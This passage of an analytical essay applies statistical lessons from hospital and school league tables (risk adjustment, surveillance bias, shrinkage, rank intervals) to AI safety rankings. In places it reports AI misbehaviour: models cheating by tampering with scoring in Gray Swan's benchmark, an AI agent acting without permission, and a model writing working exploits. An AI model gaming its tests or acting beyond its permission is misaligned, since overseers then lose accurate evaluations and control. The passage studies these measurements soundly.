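The state applies the same formula to individual surgeons, and its figures for 1990 to 1992 contain real reversals of this kind. One surgeon lost 3.26% of patients and another lost 2.49%. The first surgeon's patients were much sicker, with an expected death rate of 4.06%, compared with 2.17% for the second's. After adjustment, the first surgeon's rate was 2.40% and the second's was 3.43%.

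An adjusted rate compares a hospital with others in the same period, not with a fixed standard. The state average in those years was 2.99%, so an adjusted rate of 2.5% was better than average. By 2016 the average was 1.67%, according to Long Island Press' *Northwell Health Cardiac Surgery Programs Among New York's Best* (2019), and 2.5% would have been much worse than average. The adjustment also covers only the risks in the model. Surgeons who doubt that it accounts fully for high-risk patients have a reason to turn those patients away.

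Value added applies the same idea to schools by measuring a school's results after allowing for its pupils' earlier attainment. English pupils take GCSE examinations at about 16, and many take A-levels two years later. Suppose pupils at one school average 18 A-level points, when pupils with similar GCSE results usually average 20. Pupils at a second school average 14, when pupils with GCSE results like theirs usually average 12. The second school has done more for its pupils, even though its results are lower.

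Goldstein and Spiegelhalter compared raw and adjusted A-level results for 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges. For students in the middle half of the GCSE range, the correlation between schools' raw and adjusted results was 0.59. Raw averages therefore accounted for only about a third of the variation in adjusted results, and some schools with high raw averages had low adjusted ones.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter consider adjustment necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient. One school may do better with weak pupils and another with strong ones, in which case no single ranking is right for every family. Adjusting for attainment at 11 was also not enough to compare results at 16 fairly, because the primary school that pupils had attended still made a difference.

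Hospital raters should adjust for how ill patients are when they arrive, since the hospital did not cause their illness. They should not adjust for the number and training of staff. If they did, a hospital where patients died because it had too few nurses would look no worse than any other.

### Surveillance bias

Adjustment cannot make a comparison fair if some organisations find more of their own failures than others do. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) investigated this problem for blood clots after surgery in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*. These clots can be fatal but often cause no obvious symptoms, so a hospital may find them only if it scans the patient. American hospitals' clot rates were widely published as a measure of quality.

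The researchers analysed insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and reported 5.0 clots per 1,000. The quarter that scanned most did 167 scans per 1,000 patients and reported 13.5 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for patients' risks. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often, yet they reported 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients, against 4.8 at the hospitals with the fewest such signs. Patients who chose a hospital for its low reported clot rate would therefore have tended to avoid the better ones.

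Some of the link between scanning and clot rates may arise because hospitals whose patients have more clots have more reason to scan. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (2014) acknowledges that critics also questioned the use of administrative records to count clots and adjust for risk. But the hospitals that scanned most found roughly one clot for every 12 scans, while those that scanned least found one for every six. This suggests that the hospitals that scanned most were scanning patients with weaker signs of a clot, and so finding clots that other hospitals missed.

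A safety ranking can penalize an AI developer for testing thoroughly and publishing what it finds. Suppose two companies' models each have ten serious faults. One company tests thoroughly and publishes the eight faults it finds, and the other runs a brief test and publishes one. A rater who counted published faults would rank the less careful company higher.

Most of the AI rankings avoid this by crediting companies for looking for problems. In its Risk Assessment domain, the Future of Life Institute scores how well companies test, and its reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. In *What do you do when evidence changes?*, Bilimoria suggests something similar for hospitals. He recommends returning to process measures where an outcome measure cannot validly determine quality, but adds that the existing process measures for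 clots covered only the 24 hours around surgery.

Disclosure can still count against a company. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use, and it is the only company the Institute tells to assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread. Other companies may do the same or worse, but the reviewers had no disclosure from them to criticise. OpenAI nevertheless led the Risk Assessment domain.

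The indicator on major safety incidents is more vulnerable to surveillance bias. It covers publicly reported incidents, so a company's record depends partly on how closely journalists, lawyers and users watch it. The Institute also considers how companies respond, and reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud credit for dealing properly with an AI agent that had acted without permission. Outside tests address the bias more completely. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model in its ranking, so a developer could not look better by searching less hard for its own faults.

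### What counts as case mix for an AI company

The closest equivalents to a hospital's case mix are how capable a company's models are, how many people use them, whether anyone can download their weights, and which country's laws apply. But patients are already ill when they reach a hospital, whereas an AI company decides how powerful a model to build and how to release it. Adjusting a ranking for those decisions is like adjusting a hospital's death rate for its choice to attempt a dangerous new operation. That would be reasonable for comparing surgeons' skill, but it would hide whether the hospital should have attempted the operation.

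Raters also have too few companies to estimate an adjustment statistically. New York's report for 2017 to 2019 drew on 69,065 heart operations, according to Northwell Health's *Northwell cardiac surgery cardiology programs rank among New Yorks best*. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies. The top three are all American, build some of the most capable models and do not release the weights of their leading ones. Each of these characteristics might help explain their scores, but no calculation on nine companies could separate the effects. xAI is also American and keeps its leading model closed, but it came seventh, so those two characteristics do not guarantee a good grade.

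The number of users would be the easiest condition to adjust for if the figures were public. Suppose one company has 500 million users and 50 serious incidents, and another has 5 million users and 5 incidents. The first has caused ten times as many incidents, but its rate per user is a tenth of the second's. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child would want to know the rate, but a regulator would also care about the total. Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its leading model, so raters cannot calculate the rate reliably.

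Releasing a model's weights affects safety and transparency differently. Anyone who downloads the weights can escape the developer's monitoring, just as a thief could, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In Stanford's transparency index, releasing the weights earns a point. Wan and colleagues found that the five developers with open leading models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but this was because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged about 30. Developers choose whether to release weights, so a safety ranking should count the effects of that choice on safety rather than adjust scores to remove them.

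### Should grades depend on capability?

The argument for taking capability into account is that how strong a safeguard must be depends on what the model could do without it. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks that exploited them, in some cases for under $50 a run. A model that cannot do this needs much less protection against hackers.

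Suppose 1,000 people ask each of two models for help with an attack, and each model's safeguards stop 99% of the requests. Ten people get help from each model. If the weaker model's help leads to a successful attack one time in 1,000 and the stronger model's help one time in 20, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 for the weaker model and 0.5 for the stronger one, a fiftyfold difference. Giving both companies the same grade because their safeguards stop the same share of requests would not show this difference. To be as safe as the weaker model, the stronger one would have to stop 99.98% of requests.

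The same reasoning favours developers with weaker models. The Institute applies its absolute standards regardless of a company's size or location, even to DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten. A developer some way behind the leaders could reasonably object to failing Existential Safety for lacking a plan to control systems it is not close to building.

But a company needs to test a model to know that it is harmless, and the companies further behind have published the least testing. The Institute's reviewers found little or nothing to assess in this area at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. A rater who made allowances for these companies would be assuming that their models lack dangerous abilities. A position on a general leaderboard is poor evidence for that assumption because it does not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. It also goes out of date quickly.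 DeepSeek, for example, released its V4 model after the Institute had made its selection.

Copying the hospital formula could also excuse poor practice. New York's model bases its predicted deaths on how the state's hospitals currently perform. If a rater predicted AI incidents from capability in the same way, the predictions for the most capable models would be based on the records of the few companies that build them. If all of those companies had weak safeguards, they would all look normal. A company could also improve its score by becoming more dangerous. Suppose its current model is expected to cause 10 incidents and causes 12, a ratio of 1.2. Its next model is expected to cause 30 and causes 27, a ratio of 0.9, so the company's adjusted score improves even though the number of incidents has more than doubled.

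This objection applies much more to scores for outcomes than to scores for safeguards. A hospital with very ill patients should expect more deaths, but it should also have more intensive-care beds, so a fair adjustment would allow for more deaths while requiring more beds. Since most indicators in the AI rankings concern safeguards and plans, adjusting for capability would usually mean demanding more of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their lead over the lower-ranked companies might shrink even though those companies had not improved.

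Unadjusted risk also matters more for public harm from AI than it does in surgery. A heart patient has the same illness whichever hospital she chooses, so the adjusted death rate is the right guide for her. Someone who might die in an AI-assisted attack does not choose the model, and is no safer because its developer did well for a company with such a powerful system.

### Differences in national law

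National law is more like a hospital's case mix, because a company has limited control over it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that differences in law make it hard to compare Chinese and American companies fairly. The Institute notes that it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary pledges, as in America, or to follow draft rules not yet in force, as in China.

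China's binding national rules require companies to register algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and, in some cases, prison. Technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use some of them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties. A draft rule can change what companies do before it takes effect. A Chinese company may therefore have less reason than an American one to publish promises of its own.

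The Institute lets its reviewers decide how much allowance to make for these rules, whereas New York applies the same formula to every hospital. The published comments suggest that the reviewers gave some credit for regulation but did not think it enough. The Institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It describes complete reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards existential risks.

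Whether legally required safeguards should earn full credit depends on what the grade is supposed to measure. A safeguard protects people equally well whether a company adopts it voluntarily or because the law requires it, so a grade for safety should count both fully. A grade for how responsibly a company behaves by choice could reasonably give less credit for obeying the law.

The legal differences do not explain all the low grades, however. According to the Institute, China has no binding national rule that explicitly covers the risks of the most advanced AI or specifies how companies should assess them. Chinese companies' failing grades in Risk Assessment therefore cannot result from reviewers overlooking an equivalent legal requirement. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which the Institute considers a leader in regulating AI safety.

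The two Chinese companies in Stanford's 2025 index averaged 29 points, against 36.5 for the American companies other than IBM. Wan and colleagues, who compiled the index, acknowledge that some indicators may assume American or Western arrangements, since Chinese companies may work with their government in other ways. To reduce the Chinese companies' disadvantage, they had a Chinese speaker carry out an extra search for information.

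### Companies that do not take part

Taking part in a rating exercise can also raise a company's score. In the 2025 transparency index, the seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged about 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25. Some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in openness. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators they could check themselves, because these depend on already public material such as the terms of use or a log of model changes. Companies that prepared reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others averaged 3.5.

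That difference is proportionally much smaller, so much of the overall gap probably comes from who wrote the report. A company can supply facts that outsiders would struggle to find, such as how it organises the teams that build its models. Companies could also respond to their initial scores, and the scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this stage, with AI21 Labs gaining 19.

These gains are legitimate in a transparency index, because a company that publishes new facts has become more transparent, but they complicate comparisons between companies. Anthropic scored 46 with a report the researchers prepared, though it commented on the result, while OpenAI scored 35 with its own report. Anthropic's lead might have been larger if it had written its own report.

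A safety rater has to decide how to score a company that provides no evidence in a domain. Giving no credit treats missing evidence as failure, but leaving the domain out would reward companies for hiding their weakest areas. Z.ai's overall score in the AI Safety Index is 0.88, including an F for Governance & Accountability, where some reviewers found little to evaluate. Without that domain, its score would be between 0.92 and 1.06, depending on the exact value of the F, which is still below Meta's 1.32.

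The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places. If answering had no connection with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but the survey also lets them describe practices that the public record does not show. Answering also earns credit directly, as one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. If the ten have equal weight, getting an A rather than an F for answering adds 0.07 points to the overall score. That is more than the 0.01 points by which Z.ai, which answered, finished one place above Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

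## How much of a rank is chance

A single reviewer could erase Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud. If four people grade a domain and one of them gives Alibaba Cloud a D instead of a D-, its overall score rises by 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or 0.0125, although neither company has changed. Every published score contains some error of this kind. Statisticians who study hospital and school rankings have worked out how to estimate this error and how much it can change the order.

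### Reliability and shrinkage

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences and not error:

- reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Variance is the average squared distance between the scores and their mean. The true variance is the variance the scores would have if a rater could measure the organisations perfectly, and the error variance is what chance adds. Reliability ranges from 0, where the ranking is no better than a random order, to 1, where the scores contain no error.

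A school's average exam result depends partly on chance, because some year groups are abler than others. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter treat each year's candidates as a sample of all the pupils the school might teach, since they want to judge the school's effect on future pupils too. The error variance of the average is then the variance between pupils divided by the number of pupils, so small schools have the least reliable results.

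Goldstein and Spiegelhalter analysed A-level results for 1993 and 1994 in one English education authority, where schools had between 8 and 81 candidates a year. They estimated a variance of 95.2 between pupils and 4.06 between schools. Those figures imply the following reliabilities for a single year's results.

| Candidates | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2 ÷ 8 = 11.9 | 4.06 ÷ (4.06 + 11.9) = 25% |
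| 44 (the average) | 2.2 | 65% |
| 81 | 1.2 | 78% |

Among schools of average size, about a third of the variation in results would be due to chance. The estimate of 4.06 is rough because it comes from few schools.

Shrinkage corrects for luck by moving each score towards the mean, and it moves unreliable scores furthest:

- shrunken score = overall mean + reliability × (observed score − overall mean)

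Suppose the overall mean is 15.8 points and two schools average 20. The school with 81 candidates gets a shrunken score of 19.1, and the school with 8 candidates gets 16.9, since one or two very able pupils could have produced its result. The small school's average will probably fall the following year even if its teaching stays the same. This is called regression to the mean, and it also means that low averages tend to rise. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter warn that it may be the only reason for an apparent improvement at a low-ranked institution.

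Kane and Staiger (2001) found that shrunken estimates predicted American schools' performance much better than a single year's average did. Shrinkage improves the estimate of how good each organisation is, but it also brings the scores closer together, which makes their order less certain.

### Rank intervals

A rank interval is the range of positions an organisation could hold given the uncertainty in the scores. *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) explains how to calculate one by simulation. Suppose clinics A, B and C have success rates of 4%, 5% and 6%. Their 95% confidence intervals, the ranges likely to contain their true rates, are 3–5%, 3–7% and 3–10%. A computer draws a plausible true rate for each clinic, ranks the three draws, and repeats this 10,000 times. C comes top in 70% of the repetitions, B in 21% and A in 9%.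 In a longer table, a clinic's rank interval is the middle 95% of its simulated ranks.

Marshall and Spiegelhalter applied this method to 52 British clinics that together carried out 25,730 treatments in a year. The clinics really did differ, with adjusted live birth rates from 4.9% to 23.7% and 18 clinics significantly above or below the national average. But the researchers could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter of the table and five in the top quarter. One clinic ranked 25th from the bottom after 1,315 treatments, but its true position could have been anywhere from 15th to 36th. Another had the sixth-highest success rate, but it had carried out only 82 treatments, so the researchers could not be confident that it belonged in the top half.

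Movements between years were even less informative. Of the 47 clinics that appeared in two successive tables, only five had a significant change in their success rate. One clinic dropped 22 places after its rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, which could easily have happened by chance. Another came last in the earlier year with no live births, but it had carried out only 22 treatments. A clinic with a true success rate of 14%, about the national average, would have a 4% chance of the same result.

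Goldstein and Spiegelhalter found similar uncertainty in a ranking of 17 New York heart surgeons. They could confidently place five surgeons in the upper or lower half of the list, and only two after shrinkage. The surgeon with the worst adjusted death rate, 5.45%, had operated on only 222 patients, and the confidence interval of 2.90% to 9.32% included the state average of 2.99%. The surgeon ranked one place better had a rate of 5.14% but 636 patients, and was reliably worse than average.

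Critics of New York's surgeon rankings blamed the risk adjustment when 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in a single year. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reply that this much movement is inevitable when a table ranks people whose results are broadly similar. The surgeon ranked last of 87 in 1993 later told a newspaper that he wanted to tell the next person in last place not to panic.

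*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows that simulated rank intervals can be too narrow when organisations are nearly equal. Suppose ten hospitals are equally good and one comes last through bad luck. The simulation starts from the observed scores, so every simulated ranking includes that bad luck, and the hospital ranks near the bottom too often. Its interval may then leave out first place, which it shares with the other nine.

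Their own method compares organisations in pairs and counts only the differences too large to be chance:

- best possible place = 1 + the number of organisations that score significantly higher
- worst possible place = the total number of organisations − the number that score significantly lower

Each organisation takes part in many comparisons, and some would look significant by luck alone. The method therefore requires a larger gap than a single comparison would, which keeps the chance of any false difference below about 5%. One of the paper's examples is a ranking of five American areas by how far children there tend to rise in income compared with their parents. Trenton comes third, but only one area scores significantly higher and only one significantly lower, so its rank interval runs from second to fourth.

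*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the 2018 mathematics results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom came 13th of 37 countries, but its rank interval ran from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have been in the top five. Ranks at the bottom of the table were much more precise, and Colombia was almost certainly last.

Errors in a ranking matter most when people act on it. Researchers in Seattle offered poor families help moving to neighbourhoods whose estimated income mobility was in the top third for the county. Mogstad and colleagues found that a neighbourhood's place in the top third could reflect only statistical uncertainty.

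### Small schools and future pupils

During the 1990s and early 2000s, American states tied incentives for schools to their pupils' test scores. California spent nearly $700 million on them in 2001, with bonuses of up to $25,000 for teachers at the schools whose scores rose most. But the median American elementary school had only 69 children in each grade, according to Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*. They found that rewards and penalties for schools at either extreme went mainly to small schools and gave large ones little incentive to improve.

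Suppose all schools are equally good, and the state gives a bonus to those whose average score is at least a fifth of a standard deviation above the norm. (The standard deviation measures how much individual pupils' scores typically vary.) A school with 20 pupils in the grade has a 19% chance of a bonus, compared with 5% for a school with 69 pupils and 0.2% for one with 200. If the state punished schools that were equally far below the norm, small schools would also receive nearly all the punishments. Kane and Staiger still concluded that accountability systems might be worthwhile.

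Company size is less of a problem in rankings of AI developers, since a small company's documents do not contain more random error than a large one's. But chance still produces more extreme scores for organisations about which a rater has less evidence. Similarly, if two reviewers grade one domain and six grade another, the first domain will have more extreme averages.

Parents who use a league table also need to know how a school will perform in the future. In England, the latest published exam results come from pupils about seven years ahead of the children now choosing a secondary school. Leckie and Goldstein (2009), in *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice*, added the uncertainty of forecasting to the uncertainty in the scores. Goldstein (2013), in *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation*, shows that about half of 266 schools from that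 study were indistinguishable from the average on value-added scores even before the forecasting uncertainty was added. Once it was added, only a handful stood out from the average or from one another. Leckie and Goldstein concluded that league tables have very little to offer as guides to choosing a school, even when they adjust for pupils' earlier attainment.

AI ratings have a much shorter delay than school ratings, but AI companies also change faster. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades used evidence up to 3 June. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer models. Someone using the grades to choose a model then would have had to assume that the companies' practices had stayed the same.

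### Where the error in AI ratings comes from

Chance can affect the grades a rater gives to policies, even though there is no sample of patients or pupils. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers the same evidence on all nine companies, but another equally qualified panel could have graded that evidence differently. Judging the effect of chance requires knowing how much the scores would change if the Institute repeated the exercise with a different panel, a slightly different grading scale or a different closing date.

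Reviewers are the most obvious source of error. Each decides how much weight to give the indicators in a domain, and some penalize missing evidence more than others. Two reviewers may also interpret the wording of the grading scale differently and disagree about what counts as adequate testing. A larger panel would average out some of these differences, but it would not correct a badly worded scale that misleads all reviewers in the same way.

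The closing date can favour one company over another by accident. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the December 2025 edition on 8 November, and notes that the grades therefore don't reflect new models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5.1), Google DeepMind (Gemini 3 Pro) and xAI (Grok 4.1). A company that published a good safety report on 7 November would have received credit for it, while a competitor that did so two days later would have had to wait for the next edition.

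Hospital raters can estimate their error from the number of patients and deaths. Outsiders can't estimate the error in the AI Safety Index without knowing how far its reviewers disagreed, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, publishing only averages without a margin of error. SaferAI publishes every score with its reasoning, so other researchers could score the same frameworks again and measure the disagreement.

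### An example with assumed figures

A calculation with plausible numbers can still show which differences are large enough to take seriously. The following figures are assumptions, not estimates of the real index. Suppose four reviewers grade every domain, their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.7 (about two thirds of a letter grade), and all their errors are independent. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is then:

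- standard error of a domain score = 0.7 ÷ √4 = 0.35
- standard error of an overall score = 0.35 ÷ √6 = 0.14
- standard error of the difference between two overall scores = 0.14 × √2 = 0.20

Chance alone produces a difference of more than about two standard errors only one time in 20. In a single comparison, a reader can therefore be reasonably sure that a gap is real only if it exceeds 0.40.

In the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind in third place was 0.91 points ahead of xAI in fourth, or four and a half standard errors. The five companies from fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other, less than one standard error. If all five had been equally good, error alone would usually have spread them out more.

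The pairwise method of Mogstad and colleagues turns these assumed errors into rank intervals. With seven comparisons for each company, two companies' scores have to differ by more than about 0.53 before the method can be used to rank one above the other.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Published place | Rank interval under the assumed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 1–3 |
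| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 2–3 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 4–8 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5 | 4–8 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 6 | 4–8 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 7 | 4–8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 8 | 4–8 |

Each of these intervals applies to one company alone. To be 95% confident about all eight companies at once, a reader would need gaps of about 0.61, and by that standard even Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be too close to tell apart.

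The reliability of the whole table is still high. The variance of the eight scores is 0.46 and the assumed error variance is 0.02, so about 96% of the variation would reflect real differences in what the panel was grading. Nearly all of that comes from the gap between the top three and the other five. The variance among the bottom five is only 0.006, less than the assumed error variance, so the estimated reliability of their order is zero, despite the 96% figure for the whole table.

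Comparing the two editions gives some support for this picture without assuming anything about error. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.79 for the eight companies in both. For the five companies ranked fourth to eighth in December, it is 0.1, so their order in July 2026 was almost unrelated to their order seven months earlier. This is what a ranking determined mostly by chance would look like, though real changes at the companies could also have caused it.

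Meta's score rose by 0.22 between the editions, or about 1.1 standard errors. An unchanged company's score would move at least that far by chance more than a quarter of the time, so under these assumptions chance alone could explain the rise. Meta would have placed fourth in July even with its December score of 1.10, because xAI had dropped and Z.ai had fallen to 0.88.

xAI's score fell by 0.52, or about 2.6 standard errors, which chance would produce only 1% of the time for any one company. If none of the eight companies had really changed, there would still be about an 8% chance that at least one score would move that far. But DeepSeek's score also fell, by 0.55, and the chance of two such movements is about 0.3%. Noise of the assumed size is therefore a poor explanation for both falls. xAI's score may still have dropped without its safety getting worse, because the company stopped answering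 the Institute's survey and the indicators also changed.

### Errors that reviewers share

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. A reviewer who distrusts a company may mark it down in every domain, and the average of six domains will then contain much of the same error six times over. If the errors in any two domains have a correlation of r, the standard error of the overall score becomes:

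- 0.35 × √((1 + 5r) ÷ 6)

| Correlation between domain errors | Standard error of an overall score | Standard error of a difference | Gap needed in a single comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

If grading errors have a correlation of 0.5 across domains, xAI's fall of 0.52 could easily be noise. If the correlation is 1, so could the gap of 0.91 between third and fourth place. A correlation of 1 is unrealistic because different reviewers grade different domains, but some correlation is likely where the same person grades several.

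Errors that affect all companies equally don't distort comparisons within an edition. If a strict reviewer gives every company half a grade less than other reviewers would, every score falls but the gaps between companies stay the same. If such shared strictness accounts for half of the error variance, the standard error of a difference between two companies falls from 0.20 to 0.14, and a gap of 0.28 is enough to separate them. Anthropic's lead of 0.36 over OpenAI in December would then be more than noise, but the five companies at the bottom would still be too close to separate.

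A change of panel, like the one in 2026, can distort comparisons between editions because one panel may be stricter overall than the other. The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell by 0.16. If a stricter panel caused all of that fall, then after correcting for it, Meta's score rose by 0.38, xAI's fell by 0.36 and DeepSeek's fell by 0.39. All three changes would be just inside the limit of 0.40, so there would be no reason to treat xAI's fall as real and Meta's rise as chance.

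The average could also have fallen because the companies got worse. The reviewers said several had weakened their safety commitments, and the published averages cannot distinguish a real decline across the industry from stricter grading. Someone with the individual grades could begin to separate the two by comparing only the grades from the six reviewers who served on both panels.

### Letter grades near a boundary

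Converting scores into letters can make a very small change look important. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C between the editions when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. The Future of Life Institute's table marks the change with a downward arrow, although the text of its July report still mistakenly gives the grade as C+. The fall of 0.03 is about a seventh of the assumed standard error of a difference. If one of the four reviewers in a domain lowered one grade by a full letter, the overall score would fall by 0.04.

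Letter grades can also exaggerate the difference between two companies in the same edition. In December, DeepSeek scored 1.02 and received a D, while Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98 and received a D-. xAI also received a D, with a score of 1.17. Judged by letters alone, DeepSeek looks closer to xAI than to Alibaba Cloud, but its score was closer to Alibaba Cloud's.

One of the Institute's main findings in July was that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. The American company, xAI, scored 0.65, which was 0.05 short of the D- it needed to pass. If 0.65 were its true score and the standard error were 0.14, another panel would have a 36% chance of passing it, and the list of failures might then have included no American company.

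Most of the letter bands are 0.3 points wide, about twice the assumed standard error. A company whose true score could be anywhere in such a band would get the wrong letter more than a third of the time. Wider bands would put fewer companies near a boundary but make each mistake larger.

### Sampling error in model tests

Rankings that test models have something much closer to a sample of patients, such as the repeated runs in Gray Swan's benchmark for cheating. If each run were independent, like a toss of a weighted coin, the standard error of the cheating rate would follow the binomial formula:

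- standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the cheating rate and n is the number of runs. Suppose each model does 500 runs, 20 in each of 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate of 4.1% then has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% has a standard error of 0.4 points. The gap between them is 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, so chance alone would be very unlikely to explain Astra's lead.

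For rare events, comparing counts is more exact. Chetverikov and colleagues describe this method for opinion polls. If two parties are equally popular, a person who chose one of the two is equally likely to have chosen either. The same reasoning works approximately for two models with the same number of runs. Suppose one model cheats in 4 of 500 runs and another in 20 of 500, making 24 cheating runs in total. If the models were equally prone to cheat, the chance that 20 or more of the 24 would belong to the second model would be less than 0.1%.

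Both calculations treat the 500 runs as independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. A model that finds a way to tamper with the scoring in one run will often find it again in the next, and a scenario that offers little temptation may produce no cheating however often Gray Swan repeats it. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a cheating rate of 4%. If it cheats in only a fifth of its runs of that scenario, and still never in the others, its rate is 0.8%. The whole difference between two models with Fable's and Astra's scores could therefore come from one of the 25 scenarios.

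Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent runs would contain the same amount of information:

- effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation between runs of the same scenario)

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the 500 runs are equivalent to only about 75 independent runs (500 ÷ 6.7). The standard errors rise to 2.3 points for Fable and 1.0 for Astra, and the standard error of the difference rises to 2.5, so the gap of 3.3 points could be due to chance. Running each scenario 1,000 times instead of 20 would raise the effective number of runs only to about 83. Gray Swan would need more scenarios to reduce the error much further.

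It could also compare the models scenario by scenario. If the scenarios that lead one model to misbehave tend to do the same to the other, they share part of the error, and that part cancels out, as it does with a strict reviewer. Outsiders would need the results for each scenario to do this.

The largest differences would remain after any reasonable correction. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the standard error of that rate would be less than 6 points even with only 75 effective runs, so it is plainly worse than Astra on these tests. Whether it is also worse than Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9%, is much less certain, because the gap is 12 points and the standard error of the difference would be about 8.

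## Why rankings of the same companies disagree

Even raters whose scores contained no chance error could rank the same companies differently. SaferAI puts Meta just above Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Such disagreements have three possible sources:

- Scope is what a rater includes. AI Lab Watch counted companies' published safety research, and SaferAI does not.
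- Measurement is how a rater scores something it includes. Two raters may both cover security, but one may ask what a company has disclosed and the other how well it would withstand an attack.
- Weight is how much each part contributes to the composite score.

Rankings can disagree about how well companies protect their trained models from theft because they measure different things. Stanford's 2025 transparency index (Wan et al.) scored only whether a company disclosed its security measures, and eight of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic and Google, earned the point. AI Lab Watch (2025) scored whether companies were preparing to keep their models safe from the most capable hacking organisations. It gave Google DeepMind 5%, Anthropic 3% and the other five companies zero. Both results could be correct, since a company can disclose defences that are still far too weak to stop a determined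 government.

### Evidence from hospital and sustainability ratings

*National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores and May Generate Confusion Instead of Clarity* (Austin, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared four national ratings of American hospitals, from U.S. News & World Report, HealthGrades, Consumer Reports and the Leapfrog Group. No hospital was a high performer in all four. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated as high performers, only 10% were high performers in any of the others.

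Hospital rankings disagree partly because some lists of top hospitals are far shorter than others and have no room for many of the hospitals on the longer ones. But Austin and colleagues think the likely explanation is that each system has its own focus, methods and preferred measures. For example, U.S. News looks for hospitals that handle difficult cases well, while Leapfrog's safety grade covers errors, infections and injuries. A hospital with excellent surgeons and poor hygiene could do well in the first and badly in the second.

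Austin and colleagues did not work out how much each difference contributed. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) did this for another kind of rating in *Aggregate Confusion*. Investors buy sustainability ratings, which score companies on their environmental record, their treatment of people and the way they are run. The correlations between six leading raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, so that they could see which categories each rater covered, how it scored them and how much they counted. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

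| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% |
| Scope | 38% |
| Weight | 6% |

Rankings disagree largely because raters use different evidence to measure the same thing. One rater may judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue it. Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which a rater's general opinion of a company influences the scores it gives that company in particular categories.

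The percentages may not carry over to AI. Berg and colleagues studied hundreds of companies that all six raters covered, but SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute have only five in common: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Five companies are too few to estimate a three-way split reliably. The three categories are still useful, and with so few companies a reader can trace a particular disagreement by hand.

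### Meta and Google DeepMind

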